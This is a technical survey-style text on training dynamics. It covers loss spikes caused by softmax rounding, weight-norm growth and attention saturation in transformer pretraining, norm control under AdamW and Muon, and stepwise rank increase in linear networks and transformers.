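For an epsilon of 10⁻⁸, −ln ε is 18.4, just above the 32-bit threshold, so the default setting causes the rounding error. For 10⁻⁷ it is 16.1, just below the threshold, and the standard loss settles without spikes. For 10⁻¹⁶ it is 36.8, above even the 64-bit threshold, and the standard 64-bit loss fails as well.

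Without weight decay, a single spike can undo generalization. Barron and colleagues trained a two-layer MLP on *a*² + *b*² modulo 97 with an epsilon of 10⁻¹⁶, using either the standard loss or a corrected version. Both reached 61% test accuracy. Around step 1,250, the standard loss hit the threshold and accuracy dropped to 23%, while accuracy with the corrected loss continued to 85%. On *a*³ + *b*, the spike cut accuracy from 60% to 21%.

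In other networks without weight decay, spikes coincide with better generalization. Liu, Cao and colleagues saw test accuracy on modular division rise at each spike until it reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. Prieto and colleagues suggest that a spike helps by pulling the network out of full collapse, so it can learn again. Barron and colleagues propose that in networks with LayerNorm and no weight decay, each spike enlarges the weights and so acts as an accidental cut in the learning rate. That can't fully explain the benefit, since Liu, Cao and colleagues switched LayerNorm off in their main transformer runs on this task. Neither group tested whether the network would have generalized just as well without spikes.

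A more accurate loss also does not always mean smaller logits. In a language model trained for 100,000 steps, Liu, Cao and colleagues found that about 4,000 of the 131,072 tokens (word-pieces) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Computing the loss in 64-bit arithmetic raised the average logit from 183 to 498. They attribute this to the uneven frequency of words, which pulls the rows of the output matrix in a shared direction even without rounding error.

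### Curvature and rounding compared

| Observation | Curvature explanation | Rounding explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Raising epsilon to 10⁻⁵ removes slingshots | Expected: the curvature limit rises 1,000-fold | Expected: returning gradients cause much smaller steps |
| Computing only the loss in 64-bit removes them | Not expected | Expected |
| Smaller learning rates give more of them | Opposite: the limit 2ε/η rises as η falls | No clear prediction |
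| Curvature peaks when the norm levels off | Expected | Possible, as a result of the spike |
| They also occur with hinge loss | No clear prediction | Not expected |

The 64-bit result is the strongest evidence that rounding is the cause. Liu, Cao and colleagues also trained a narrow network that had loss spikes both early and late. In 64-bit arithmetic the late spikes disappeared and the early ones remained. Curvature can therefore cause spikes in the same run, but earlier, while the loss is still large enough for curvature to matter.

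Their theoretical argument against curvature is weaker. They prove that the curvature of the cross-entropy loss falls to zero as the network's predicted probabilities for its answers approach 1, and conclude that the curvature ends up far below the limit. But they use the gradient descent limit of 2,000, whereas Adam's limit can be as low as 0.00002. At a margin of 16.6, the curvature with respect to the correct logit is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. With the feature norm of 100 that they report, the curvature along the last-layer weights could be 10,000 times larger, or 0.0006, which is above 0.00002.

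Rounding in the softmax does not explain every slingshot. *the slingshot helps with learning*, a LessWrong post, reports slingshots in one-hidden-layer MLPs trained on sparse parity with hinge loss, which has no softmax. Hinge loss is exactly zero once an example's margin passes a threshold, so its gradients can also drop to zero and return, without any rounding. The post's explanation only partly carries over to cross-entropy. The common factor may be gradients that vanish and then return when the optimizer has a small epsilon.

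### Reading a cyclic norm curve

A staircase in the last-layer norm shows that the network has fitted its training data and that Adam has been running with very small gradients. It doesn't show that the network has generalized or is about to. In their epsilon sweep over several algorithmic tasks, Thilak and colleagues found slingshots without grokking in some runs. Their vision transformers on CIFAR-10 usually reached their best test accuracy after the first slingshot, but with some settings they reached it before. Conversely, networks grok without slingshots under the corrected loss, and in Thilak and colleagues' runs, strong weight decay removed the slingshots and led to fast generalization.

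Before reading anything into the cycles, it is worth checking the arithmetic:

1. Find the number format of the loss calculation, which can differ from that of the weights, along with epsilon and the weight decay. Under weight decay, compare ln(1/ε) with the threshold for that format. Without weight decay the margin has no such ceiling, so a long enough run can cross any threshold.
2. Load a checkpoint from the growth phase, compute the training logits, and convert them to 64-bit before calculating each margin. Count the examples past the threshold. Counting the examples with a loss of exactly zero during training is a quicker version of the same test.
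3. Restart from a checkpoint saved before the first spike, with the optimizer's running averages, and compute only the loss in 64-bit or with the corrected formula. If the spikes disappear, rounding caused them. If they remain, curvature or a loss such as hinge loss is the likelier cause.

The restart also shows whether the spikes mattered for generalization, because the two runs are identical up to that checkpoint. If test accuracy rises in both, generalization did not depend on the slingshots.

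Barron and colleagues' first published code for the corrected formula returned invalid gradients when all logits but one were effectively minus infinity, as happens in attention layers that mask later tokens. Maaz found the fault with an automated test that checks whether the gradients of each output probability sum to zero. Barron and colleagues have since replaced the code, and they state that their experiments used an internal version without the fault. Running the same test on the loss code of any training setup also detects softmax collapse. For example, PyTorch's standard softmax fails the test in 64-bit arithmetic when the logits are 0 and 37.

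## Reading norm growth and attention saturation in transformer pretraining

The weight norm changes a great deal during pretraining, the long run in which a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming pieces of text. It often rises to a peak and then falls, as in grokking, but in pretraining the learning rate and weight decay explain most of this pattern.

### Square-root growth in T5

In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) gave the first careful account of norm growth in transformers. They used 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a 220-million-parameter language model that Google trained with AdaFactor, a relative of Adam that needs less memory. They measured only the encoder's weights, the half of the network that reads the input, and left out the embeddings because rarely updated embeddings can hide the trend in the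 other weights.

The norm grew in proportion to √*t*, where *t* is the number of training steps, with an *r*² of 1.00. The norms of later layers grew faster than those of earlier ones but followed the same curve. The fit does not determine the exponent precisely, because a norm growing as *t*^0.4 or *t*^0.6, sampled at evenly spaced steps, would also give an *r*² of 1.00 against √*t* after rounding.

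A random walk produces this rate. If θ is the vector of all weights and δ the change in one step, then

$$\lVert\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = \lVert\theta_t\rVert^2 + 2\,\theta_t\cdot\delta_t + \lVert\delta_t\rVert^2.$$

In a space with millions of dimensions, a random step is almost exactly perpendicular to the current weights, so the middle term is close to zero and the squared lengths add up. With steps of constant length *s*,

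$$\lVert\theta_t\rVert^2 \approx \lVert\theta_0\rVert^2 + s^2 t,$$

and the norm eventually grows as √*t*. Starting from zero, 10,000 random steps of length 1 give a norm of about 100, whereas 10,000 steps in the same direction would give 10,000.

Merrill and colleagues checked both conditions on the T5 checkpoints. The cosine similarity between the change in the weights and the weights themselves rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell towards zero. Late in training, the length of the changes grew only slightly.

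Step length stays constant only under some combinations of optimizer and learning rate schedule. T5's learning rate fell as 1/√*t*, but Merrill and colleagues argue that the updates grew with the weights, which cancelled the fall. Under Adam, step length is roughly proportional to the learning rate and doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so with the same schedule the squared norm would grow only as the logarithm of *t*. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, seven-eighths of the growth in the squared norm comes in the first half of the run. The norm curve then flattens even if the model is still learning.

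The cosine similarity between consecutive T5 checkpoints also approached 1, and Merrill and colleagues took this as a sign that the direction of the weights converges. But the similarity also approaches 1 in a random walk. If the walk's squared norm grows in proportion to *t*, the similarity is √(100/101), or 0.995, between checkpoints 100 and 101, but only √(25/100), or 0.5, between checkpoints 25 and 100. Comparing checkpoints that are far apart would show whether the direction has settled.

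### How growing weights saturate attention

Attention computes a score for each earlier symbol by taking the dot product of a query and a key, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights that sum to 1. One weight matrix produces the queries and another produces the keys. If normalization keeps the layer's inputs at the same scale, multiplying all the network's weights by *c* multiplies the scores by *c*².

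Suppose an attention head gives two symbols scores of 2 and 1. Softmax depends only on the gap between the scores, which is 1, and gives the higher-scoring symbol an attention weight of 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹) = 0.73. Doubling all the model's weights quadruples the scores to 8 and 4, which raises the attention weight to 0.98. The table gives this attention weight for three starting gaps.

| All weights multiplied by | Starting gap 1 | Starting gap 0.01 | Tie |
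|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.510 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.522 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.731 | 0.5 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.9999 | 0.5 |

As *c* grows, attention concentrates on the symbol with the highest score, or equally on all symbols that tie exactly for it. Merrill and colleagues call the limit for infinite *c* a saturated network. Saturation also slows learning of the attention scores. For two symbols with weights *p* and 1 − *p*, the output changes in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) when a score changes. This factor is 0.20 when the scores differ by 1 and 0.0001 when they differ by 9, so the gradient that reaches the scores is about 1,600 times smaller at the larger gap. In Lyle and colleagues' experiments, nearly all-or-nothing attention also kept a transformer from generalizing when its weight norm could not shrink.

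To measure saturation, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights of a trained model by 1,000 and computed the cosine similarity between the layer outputs before and after. They averaged this over 100 English sentences for four language models:

- T5 and XLNet reached at least 0.9 in the final layer.
- RoBERTa reached 0.94 in the second-to-last layer and 0.65 in the last.
- BERT was lower than the others. Merrill and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa, which has a similar design, is more saturated because its training was longer.
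- Randomly initialized versions scored close to 0, except for T5, whose trained version still scored higher.

They also trained small transformers of 38 million parameters on two text datasets, and the models reached a saturation score of 1.00. They then scaled up the weights of the models trained on one dataset, the Penn Treebank, and counted how many positions each attention head used. Most heads used either one position or about 41, the average number available. Heads that average over all available positions therefore also count as saturated, so a high saturation score does not mean that attention is sharp.

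By their theorem, a network approaches its saturated version if every weight grows at the same rate towards a fixed direction. The √*t* growth does not show that this condition holds, because a random walk's norm also grows at that rate while its direction keeps changing. The saturation measurements compare trained models with untrained ones, so they don't show when saturation developed or whether norm growth caused it. A more direct check is to record the largest attention weight in each head on the same text at every checkpoint.

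Newer designs weaken the link between weight norm and attention saturation. Several models in recent optimizer studies use QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys before taking their dot product. This cancels the scale of the query and key matrices, so growth in those matrices no longer sharpens attention.

### The norm at which growth and decay balance

Weight decay eventually stops the growth from random steps. Let *W* be one weight matrix with norm *R*, and let *u* be the optimizer's update before the learning rate multiplies it, with a typical norm *U*. One step is

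$$W' = (1-\eta\lambda)W - \eta u.$$

If *u* has no tendency to point along *W*, the squared norm becomes

$$R'^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2R^2 + \eta^2U^2.$$

At the balance point the norm stays the same, so $R^2\left(1-(1-\eta\lambda)^2\right) = \eta^2U^2$. For small ηλ, the factor in brackets is about 2ηλ, which gives

$$R^2 \approx \frac{\eta\,U^2}{2\lambda}.$$

The balance norm therefore grows with the square root of the learning rate, because the squared length of a random step is proportional to η². For a steady gradient, the balance is *w* = *r*/λ, which does not depend on the learning rate. This fits the nearly constant norm at grokking in Truong and colleagues' MLP. Under the random-step formula, that norm would have changed about threefold over their range of learning rates.

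Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, worked out the balance without assuming that successive updates are unrelated. Momentum averages past gradients, so each update resembles the one before it. Their formula is

$$R_\star = \eta\,U\sqrt{\frac{1+2\alpha C_\alpha}{1-\alpha^2}}, \qquad \alpha = 1-\eta\lambda,$$

where $C_\alpha$ sums the correlations between an update and the earlier ones, with older updates counting less. In their idealized AdamW, where the gradients are pure noise, momentum makes each update shorter and more like its predecessors. These two effects nearly cancel, and the typical weight settles near √(η/2λ). The table shows this value for a decay of 0.1, with the number of steps the squared norm needs to close about two-thirds of its gap to the balance point, which is 1/(2ηλ).

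| Learning rate | Typical weight at balance | Steps to close two-thirds of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.141 | 1,250 |
| 0.002 | 0.100 | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 0.071 | 5,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.022 | 50,000 |

As the learning rate falls, the balance point drops and the norm follows it more and more slowly. Near the end of a run whose learning rate goes to zero, the norm stops changing because the steps are too small to move it.

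At the usual settings of η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the formula gives a typical weight of 0.022 from noise alone. The typical weight in Truong and colleagues' network at grokking was 0.18, so most of the norm must have come from consistent gradients rather than noise.

Wen and colleagues tested the pretraining version on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained with AdamW. The norms of its query, key and value matrices rose quickly during warmup, the early phase in which the learning rate increases, and fell as the learning rate decayed. The gradient norms rose late in training. When the scale of a matrix doesn't affect the loss, halving the matrix doubles its gradient, so shrinking weights alone can make gradients rise late in a run.

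They also trained two models with the same product ηλ, one with η = 0.002 and λ = 0.2, the other with η = 0.004 and λ = 0.1. The training loss curves nearly overlapped, but the query and key norms in the layer they plotted were about twice as large in the run with the higher learning rate. When a matrix's scale cancels, doubling both its norm and its learning rate leaves the effective learning rate unchanged, so two models can learn at the same speed with very different norms. This experiment does not distinguish noise from a steady push as the cause of the larger norms, because *r*/λ also doubles when λ is halved. The norm's fall during learning-rate decay is better evidence for the noise formula.

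The noise model ignores any consistent direction in the gradients, so it describes the general shape of a norm curve better than its details. It also applies only when there are enough steps. Merrill and colleagues trained small AdamW models for one epoch with different weight decays and found that a decay of 0.01 usually did not prevent norm growth. At a learning rate of 0.001, closing two-thirds of the gap to equilibrium would take 50,000 steps, but an epoch of their dataset lasts only a few thousand, so their result gives little evidence about long runs.

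Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, changed the shape of the norm curve by changing the decay rule. Apte multiplied the decay coefficient by the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak, η/η_max. Putting this into the balance formula gives

$$R^2 \approx \frac{\eta\,U^2}{2\lambda\,(\eta/\eta_{\max})} = \frac{\eta_{\max}U^2}{2\lambda},$$

which no longer depends on the current learning rate. In a model with 932 million parameters, the typical weight peaked early and then shrank under ordinary decay, but settled at a roughly constant value under the scaled rule. The learning rate fell tenfold in both runs, which should lower the balance norm about 3.2-fold under ordinary decay. The scaled run reached the other run's best validation loss in 264,000 steps instead of 374,000. The steady fall in the norm under ordinary decay was therefore not necessary for learning.

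### Norms under Muon

Apte's models used Muon, an optimizer that became popular for language models from 2025 onwards. In effect, Muon sets all the singular values of the averaged gradient matrix to 1, so every direction in the update has equal strength. The update's size then depends on the matrix's shape, not the gradient's size. If each update adds at most η to the weight matrix's largest singular value and decay removes a fraction ηλ of it, that value cannot stay above 1/λ. Many implementations also multiply the update by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape, which raises this limit.

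*MuonGS* (Glentis, Li and Hong, 2026) compares four ways of controlling the norm under Muon. One, MuonH, comes from Wen and colleagues' Hyperball method, which holds each matrix at its starting norm and fixes the length of the update relative to that norm. The paper's own method, also called MuonGS, removes the part of each update that points along the current weights. Each step is then exactly perpendicular to the weights, so the squared lengths add up as in the random walk. The bounds in the table assume a constant learning rate.

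| Method | Bound on the norm after *t* steps | Measured in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Muon without decay | grows at most in proportion to *t* | much larger growth than the others |
| Muon with decay | stays below a constant | rises, then declines |
| MuonGS | grows at most in proportion to √*t* | gradual, moderate growth |
| MuonH | fixed | constant |

The measurements come from models with 160 and 400 million parameters, trained for 20,000 steps on web text. The learning rate stayed constant for the first 15% of the run and then fell linearly to zero. The runs had no warmup, so the early rise in norm under weight decay does not require one. It can happen whenever the starting norm is below the balance point.

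The weight norm grows in proportion to *t* only if the updates keep pointing outward along the weights. Glentis and colleagues built a small problem in which every Muon update does this, but the gap between the methods was smaller in their language models.

Fast norm growth lowers the effective learning rate, and raising the learning rate does not compensate because it also makes the norm grow faster. Glentis and colleagues summed the effective learning rate over the whole run. Without decay, raising the learning rate 16-fold increased this sum only from 0.165 to 0.190, while the best runs with decay reached 0.3 to 0.4. Those runs also had lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error), at about 22.0 compared with 22.5 for the best run without decay.

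The norm grew in both the worst-performing method and the best one, MuonGS, so a growing norm is not in itself a sign of poor training. In longer runs, MuonGS reached a lower perplexity than MuonH, and Glentis and colleagues estimate that MuonH would need up to 15% more training text to match it.

Lion, Hübler and colleagues (2026), in *Muown*, examined why the largest singular value also drifts upward under Muon without decay. They split it into two factors:

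$$\sigma_1^2 = g_{\max}^2 \times k.$$

Here $g_{\max}$ is the length of the longest row of the matrix, and *k* measures how much the rows point in the same direction, with longer rows counting more. If a matrix has two perpendicular rows of length 2, *k* is 1 and σ₁ is 2. If the two rows are identical, *k* is 2 and σ₁ is 2.83. Doubling every row doubles $g_{\max}$ but doesn't change *k*.

In a model with 500 million parameters, the largest singular value and the longest row grew together throughout training, while the alignment factor rose briefly early on and then stayed bounded. When Lion and colleagues held the row lengths at their starting values, the growth disappeared. So the largest singular value grew because rows became longer, rather than because the matrix concentrated on one shared direction. Their optimizer, Muown, trains the row lengths as separate variables. Over three seeds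 at this size, it reached a perplexity of 14.13, compared with 14.37 for the best Muon setting.

The split is useful for interpreting checkpoints because it can be computed from the weights alone. If the largest singular value rises with $g_{\max}$, the change is mostly one of scale. If *k* rises, the rows are aligning, which is more likely to reflect something the network has learned. Lion and colleagues did not test whether the brief early rise in *k* coincides with any change in what the model can do.

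### Separating a learning stage from the schedule

Several common features of a pretraining norm curve need no explanation beyond the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule:

| Feature | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Growth that slows roughly like √*t* | noisy steps of similar length, with little or no decay |
| Rapid rise at the start | warmup, or a starting norm below the balance point |
| Long decline after an early peak | constant decay with a falling learning rate |
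| Flattening near the end | a learning rate too small to move the norm |
| Gradient norms rising late | shrinking weights whose scale cancels |
| One run at twice another's norm | a different ratio of learning rate to decay |

A bend in the curve is a candidate for a learning stage only if the schedule does not explain it. The exact change in the squared norm under decoupled weight decay is

$$R_{t+1}^2 = \alpha_t^2R_t^2 + \eta_t^2\lVert u_t\rVert^2 - 2\alpha_t\eta_t\,\langle W_t,u_t\rangle, \qquad \alpha_t = 1-\eta_t\lambda.$$

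The first two terms depend on the decay, the learning rate and the length of the update. The last depends on whether the updates consistently push the matrix outward or inward, so it is the term most likely to reveal a learning stage. Computing it requires the update itself, which a researcher can rebuild from a checkpoint that includes the optimizer's running averages.

Even when the gradients are pure noise, the last term is nonzero, because momentum carries part of earlier updates into the current one. With β₁ = 0.9 and ηλ = 0.0004, Wen and colleagues' formula gives a cosine similarity of about −0.06 between the update and the weights. The optimizer subtracts the update, so the negative sign means that the step pushes the weights outward. Only a departure from this baseline suggests that the gradients have a consistent direction.

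Three further checks help to establish that a bend belongs to a learning stage:

1. Date the stage without using the norm, for example with the loss on a task that requires the new ability. Checkpoints need to be close together around the bend, and several seeds are needed to show that the two events move together.
2. Train again with warmup or decay at a different time. A bend that moves with the schedule while the ability appears at the same step is not evidence of learning.
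3. Train with the norm held constant, as Hyperball does. If the ability appears at about the same step, it did not need the change in norm.

Merrill and colleagues related norm growth to saturation, and Wen and colleagues and Glentis and colleagues related norms to the loss or perplexity, but none of them dated when particular abilities appeared. Researchers could compare those dates with norm growth without new training runs by using public model families that include intermediate checkpoints, such as Pythia and OLMo. They would also need the norm curve expected from each family's schedule, because an ability that emerges during warmup will coincide with a rising norm even if the two are unrelated.

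## Reading a rank that rises in steps

Networks that start from very small weights tend to learn one direction at a time, so the rank of their weight matrices can rise in steps while the loss falls in steps. In a two-layer linear network, this follows from equations that can be solved exactly. Transformers follow this pattern less closely, and some rank measures fail to show the steps even when they occur.

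### One mode at a time

Saxe and colleagues split the task of a two-layer linear network into modes, each with a strength *s*. Suppose a mode passes through the first layer with strength *a* and through the second with strength *b*, so the network has learned *u* = *ab* of it so far. Gradient descent then gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s-ab), \qquad \tau\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s-ab).$$

The other layer's strength multiplies each layer's growth. When both are tiny, neither changes much, even though the error *s* − *ab* is at its largest. If *a* = *b*, the two equations combine into the one given earlier, τ d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*). Its solution from a starting value *u*₀ is an S-shaped curve:

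$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}.$$

Setting *u* = *s*/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{s}{u_0}-1\right).$$

The table applies this to three modes, with times in units of τ, the inverse of the learning rate. The rise is the period in which a mode goes from 10% to 90% of its strength.

| Strength *s* | Half-time from 0.001 | Rise from 0.001 | Half-time from 0.1 | Rise from 0.1 |
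|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.76–1.31 | 0.46 | 0.18–0.73 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.35–2.45 | 0.74 | 0.19–1.29 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 2.35–4.55 | 1.10 | 0–2.20 |

When the modes start at 0.001, each begins to rise at about the time the previous one finishes. When they start at 0.1, all three rise together and the steps merge into one smooth curve. Each rise takes 2.2τ/*s* whatever the starting value, so a smaller starting value only lengthens the wait before the rise.

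The solution assumes that the input features are uncorrelated and equally scaled, that the two layers have equal strengths, and that the modes don't interact. Saxe and colleagues tested it on networks with 32 hidden neurons. A linear network started from small random weights followed the predicted curves closely, and so did a network with tanh, a smooth nonlinearity, although they expected the tanh result to depend on the task.

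### What the rank measures show

The next table follows the same three modes from a starting value of 0.001. The singular values are those of the product of the two layers, and the loss is half the sum of the squared differences between *u* and *s*.

| Time | Singular values | Loss | Effective rank | Stable rank | Values above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 10.49 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
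| 0.5 | 0.054, 0.007, 0.003 | 10.27 | 1.69 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 3.57, 0.17, 0.01 | 2.26 | 1.23 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 4.00, 1.83, 0.13 | 0.39 | 2.04 | 1.21 | 2 |
| 6 | 4.00, 2.00, 0.99 | 0.00 | 2.60 | 1.31 | 3 |

Effective rank starts at its maximum, even though the values are tiny. It drops when the first mode appears, climbs as the others follow, and ends below where it began. A larger random matrix starts with a much higher effective rank, so the drop is bigger. If the first checkpoint comes after the first mode has formed, only the rise is recorded.

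The early drop carries some information. By time 0.5 effective rank has almost halved, while the loss has fallen by only 2%.

The number of singular values above a fixed threshold rises from zero by one at each step. *Implicit Greedy Rank Learning in Autoencoders via Overparameterized Linear Networks* (2021) instead counted the values above 1% of the largest, and found that the resulting rank curves depended heavily on the starting spectrum. In the three-mode example, this relative count goes from 3 to 2 and back to 3, so it never shows a stage with one direction.

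Stable rank rises by much less than one at each step. The second mode adds 0.25 and the third only 0.06, so a stable-rank curve can look flat while the network is learning a new mode.

Plotting the singular values themselves on a logarithmic axis avoids these problems. While a mode is small, its curve is a straight line with slope 2*s*/τ, so its growth is visible during the plateau. Between times 0.5 and 1.3, the weakest mode grows from 0.0027 to 0.0133, which gives a slope of 2 and a strength of 1. With this strength, the half-time formula predicts that the network will have learned half of the mode at time 3.45, and this prediction is available long before the loss shows the mode.

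Forecasting a real network this way is harder because leftover randomness can hide the weak directions and growth rates can change from one stage to the next. The forecast also depends on which matrix the singular values come from. With equal layers, each layer's singular value is the square root of the product's, so 0.001 in the product is about 0.03 in each layer.

### Saddles and the starting scale

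If the weights start at exactly zero, both growth equations give zero and the network never learns. This point is a saddle, and so is every point at which the network has fully learned some of the strongest modes and nothing of the rest. If the weights start small, the network begins near the saddle at zero, and training then passes close to the others in turn. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

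Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, worked out how small the initial weights have to be for the rank to rise in steps. They gave a network of width *w* random weights with variance $w^{-\gamma}$ and let the width grow. The starting point is close to a solution and far from any saddle when γ is below 1, and the reverse is true when γ is above 1. At width 100, a typical weight is 0.1 for γ = 1 and 0.01 for γ = 2. Common initialization schemes give hidden layers a variance of about 1/*w*, which puts them at the boundary, γ = 1, so default settings don't guarantee steps.

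Jacot and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent from very small starting weights visits saddles of increasing rank until it reaches a solution. They proved this only for the path between the first two saddles.

Retraining from several starting scales is one way to test whether steps in a real run come from this mechanism. By the half-time formula, cutting *u*₀ tenfold delays a mode by about 1.15τ/*s*, which is 0.29 time units for strength 4 and 1.15 for strength 1. Smaller starting scales should therefore delay the later steps most and spread the steps apart. Steps that don't move probably have another cause, such as the learning-rate schedule.

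### Gradual rank increase in transformers

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) extended the argument to attention. The proof covers networks whose output depends on the weights only through products of pairs, $u_i v_i$. A transformer fits this description if its attention matrices are diagonal and are the only weights trained. Each diagonal entry of the key matrix then pairs with one of the query matrix, and each entry of the value matrix with one of the output matrix.

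The sum of a pair, $w_i = u_i + v_i$, obeys

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt} = w_i\, g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is the downhill slope of the loss for that product. While all the weights are tiny, $g_i$ barely changes and each pair grows exponentially at its own rate. Take two pairs with slopes of 2 and 1 that both start at 0.0001. The faster one reaches size 1 at time 4.6, when the slower one has reached only 0.01. If they start at 0.1 instead, the faster one arrives at time 1.15, and the slower one is already at 0.32.

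After the first pair has grown, the network settles at a new stationary point, the slopes change, and the race starts again among the remaining pairs. In the diagonal transformer, each stage therefore changes the rank of at most one head in one layer, by adding at most one to the rank of either its key–query product or its value–output product. As in linear networks, a smaller starting scale lengthens the plateaus but not the transitions.

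The theorem needs several conditions:

- The starting scale must be close to zero, and training must follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps.
- No two pairs may reach full size at the same moment.
- The weights must settle at a strict minimum in each stage. Under cross-entropy they can keep growing, so the theorem does not cover it.
- The network must be smooth, which rules out ReLU.

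Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested the theory on a single diagonal attention head that learned to imitate another such head. Some stages were already visible at a starting scale of 0.01, and the curves approached the predicted staircase as they lowered the scale towards 10⁻³².

They then trained full transformers with ordinary matrices, the default starting scale, Adam and cross-entropy. These included vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the language model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Because the starting weights are random and not small, they measured the stable rank of the change since initialization in each head's key–query and value–output products. This stable rank rose gradually in every setting and stayed low compared with the rank of the starting matrices. Vision transformers trained with stochastic gradient descent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 behaved similarly.

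For ordinary transformers, the evidence supports a gradual rise in rank, which is weaker than the theorem's claim of separate steps. The rank of the weight change grew less on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, so the stages were harder to see. In a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, smaller starting weights made the incremental pattern clearer and left the heads with a lower final rank, as the theory predicts. But stable rank is a poor way to count steps, as the three-mode example shows, and we can't tell from the plots whether rank increases coincide with drops in the loss.

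The result also concerns the change in the weights, not the weights themselves, which can keep a high rank from their random start. According to Boix-Adserà and colleagues, *InRank* (2023) independently found a gradual rank increase in the feedforward layers, the neuron layers between attention layers, and used it to reduce the computation needed for training.

### Attention patterns that form in stages

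Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, tracked attention heads through each stage. In their task, the next symbol depends on the previous 12, in three groups of four. Each group influences the next symbol through its own fixed matrix and matters 1.7 times as much as the next most important group.

They trained a one-block transformer with three heads using AdamW. At step 60 all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended mainly to a different group. The same kind of stages appeared when they trained without weight decay, with stochastic gradient descent, or with fresh data at every step.

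All three heads learned the same pattern first, whereas in the diagonal theory only one head gains rank per stage. The heads start nearly identical and so receive nearly identical gradients, a case that the diagonal theorem excludes by its condition against ties. Yüksel and colleagues proved, for a simplified regression version of the task, that nearly identical heads stay close together for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over their initial difference. If the heads start exactly identical, the network learns only the first pattern.

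When one head moves to a new group, the others also change. While the moving head still attends partly to the old group, its new value matrix adds an unwanted term to the output, and the other heads' value matrices develop an opposite term that cancels it. The opposite term fades once the move is complete. A rank statistic for a single head could therefore rise and fall without that head learning a new pattern. Yüksel and colleagues tracked attention weights and predictions but not rank, so this remains untested.

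### Whether each loss drop adds one direction

Even in the linear model, one drop in the loss can add several directions. Modes of strength 4 and 3.9 that start at 0.001 have half-times of 1.04 and 1.06, so the loss falls once and the rank rises by two. Yüksel and colleagues saw the same merging when they made the three groups equally important. The network learned one pattern first and then the other two together. At a ratio of 1.3 there were three stages, but they overlapped more than at 1.5.

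In their task, one pattern can also correspond to many directions. They linked each group to the next symbol with rotation-like matrices that have 50 equal singular values. A head that learns a group fully therefore needs a value matrix with about 50 equally strong directions, all of which belong to one stage. In the addition network of Nanda and colleagues, each frequency adds two directions because it uses a sine and a cosine.

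A rank step can also occur without a visible drop in the loss. In the three-mode example, the loss drops by about 8, 2 and 0.5, so the last drop is only 5% of the starting loss. Plotting the loss on a logarithmic axis helps to find such steps.

Noise could blur the steps further. Random errors in the gradient push weak modes away from zero, which in the linear model should act like a larger starting value. The experiments give little evidence of how much noise this takes. During plateaus, Boix-Adserà and colleagues disturbed only those weights of their diagonal head that had already grown, and training soon undid the change. Yüksel and colleagues used 3,000 sequences per training step, which keeps the noise low. Counting drops in the loss is therefore not a reliable way to count directions, and a rank increase has to be measured separately.

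### What Muon and Adam change

*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) writes the growth of each mode as the product of a factor common to all optimizers and one that depends on the optimizer. Modes grow very differently under Muon than under gradient descent. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) drew on earlier work by Vasudeva and colleagues to analyse a simplified Muon without momentum, which gives every direction in an update the same strength. With this optimizer, all the modes of a two-layer linear network grow together, and a mode finishes after a time proportional to √*s*, compared with 1/*s* for gradient descent.

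The modes therefore finish in reverse order, weakest first. If each layer grows by 1 per unit of time, the modes of strength 1, 2 and 4 finish at times 1, 1.41 and 2. Effective rank stays at 3 until time 1 and then falls to 2.6, while the count above 0.5 jumps from 0 to 3 in a single step. Neither measure would rise in a staircase under simplified Muon, even though the run learns the same three modes.

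Learning every direction together can also affect generalization. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with seven input sources and seven output sources. Each source had its own input or output layer, and all pairs shared one 64 × 64 matrix. The same rule applied to every input-output pair, but training included only 14 of the 49 pairs. Stochastic gradient descent and simplified Muon both fitted those 14 pairs perfectly, but only stochastic gradient descent also got the unseen pairs right.

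The rank of the shared matrix differed between the two outcomes. Under stochastic gradient descent it was about 4, the dimension of the rule, while under simplified Muon the effective rank was much higher. This is evidence that rank can reflect generalization, but the optimizer changed along with the rank, and the rule's dimension was known in advance. A low-rank solution also isn't always better. In a separate image task with a misleading extra feature, stochastic gradient descent did better when that feature was weak and Muon did better when it was strong.

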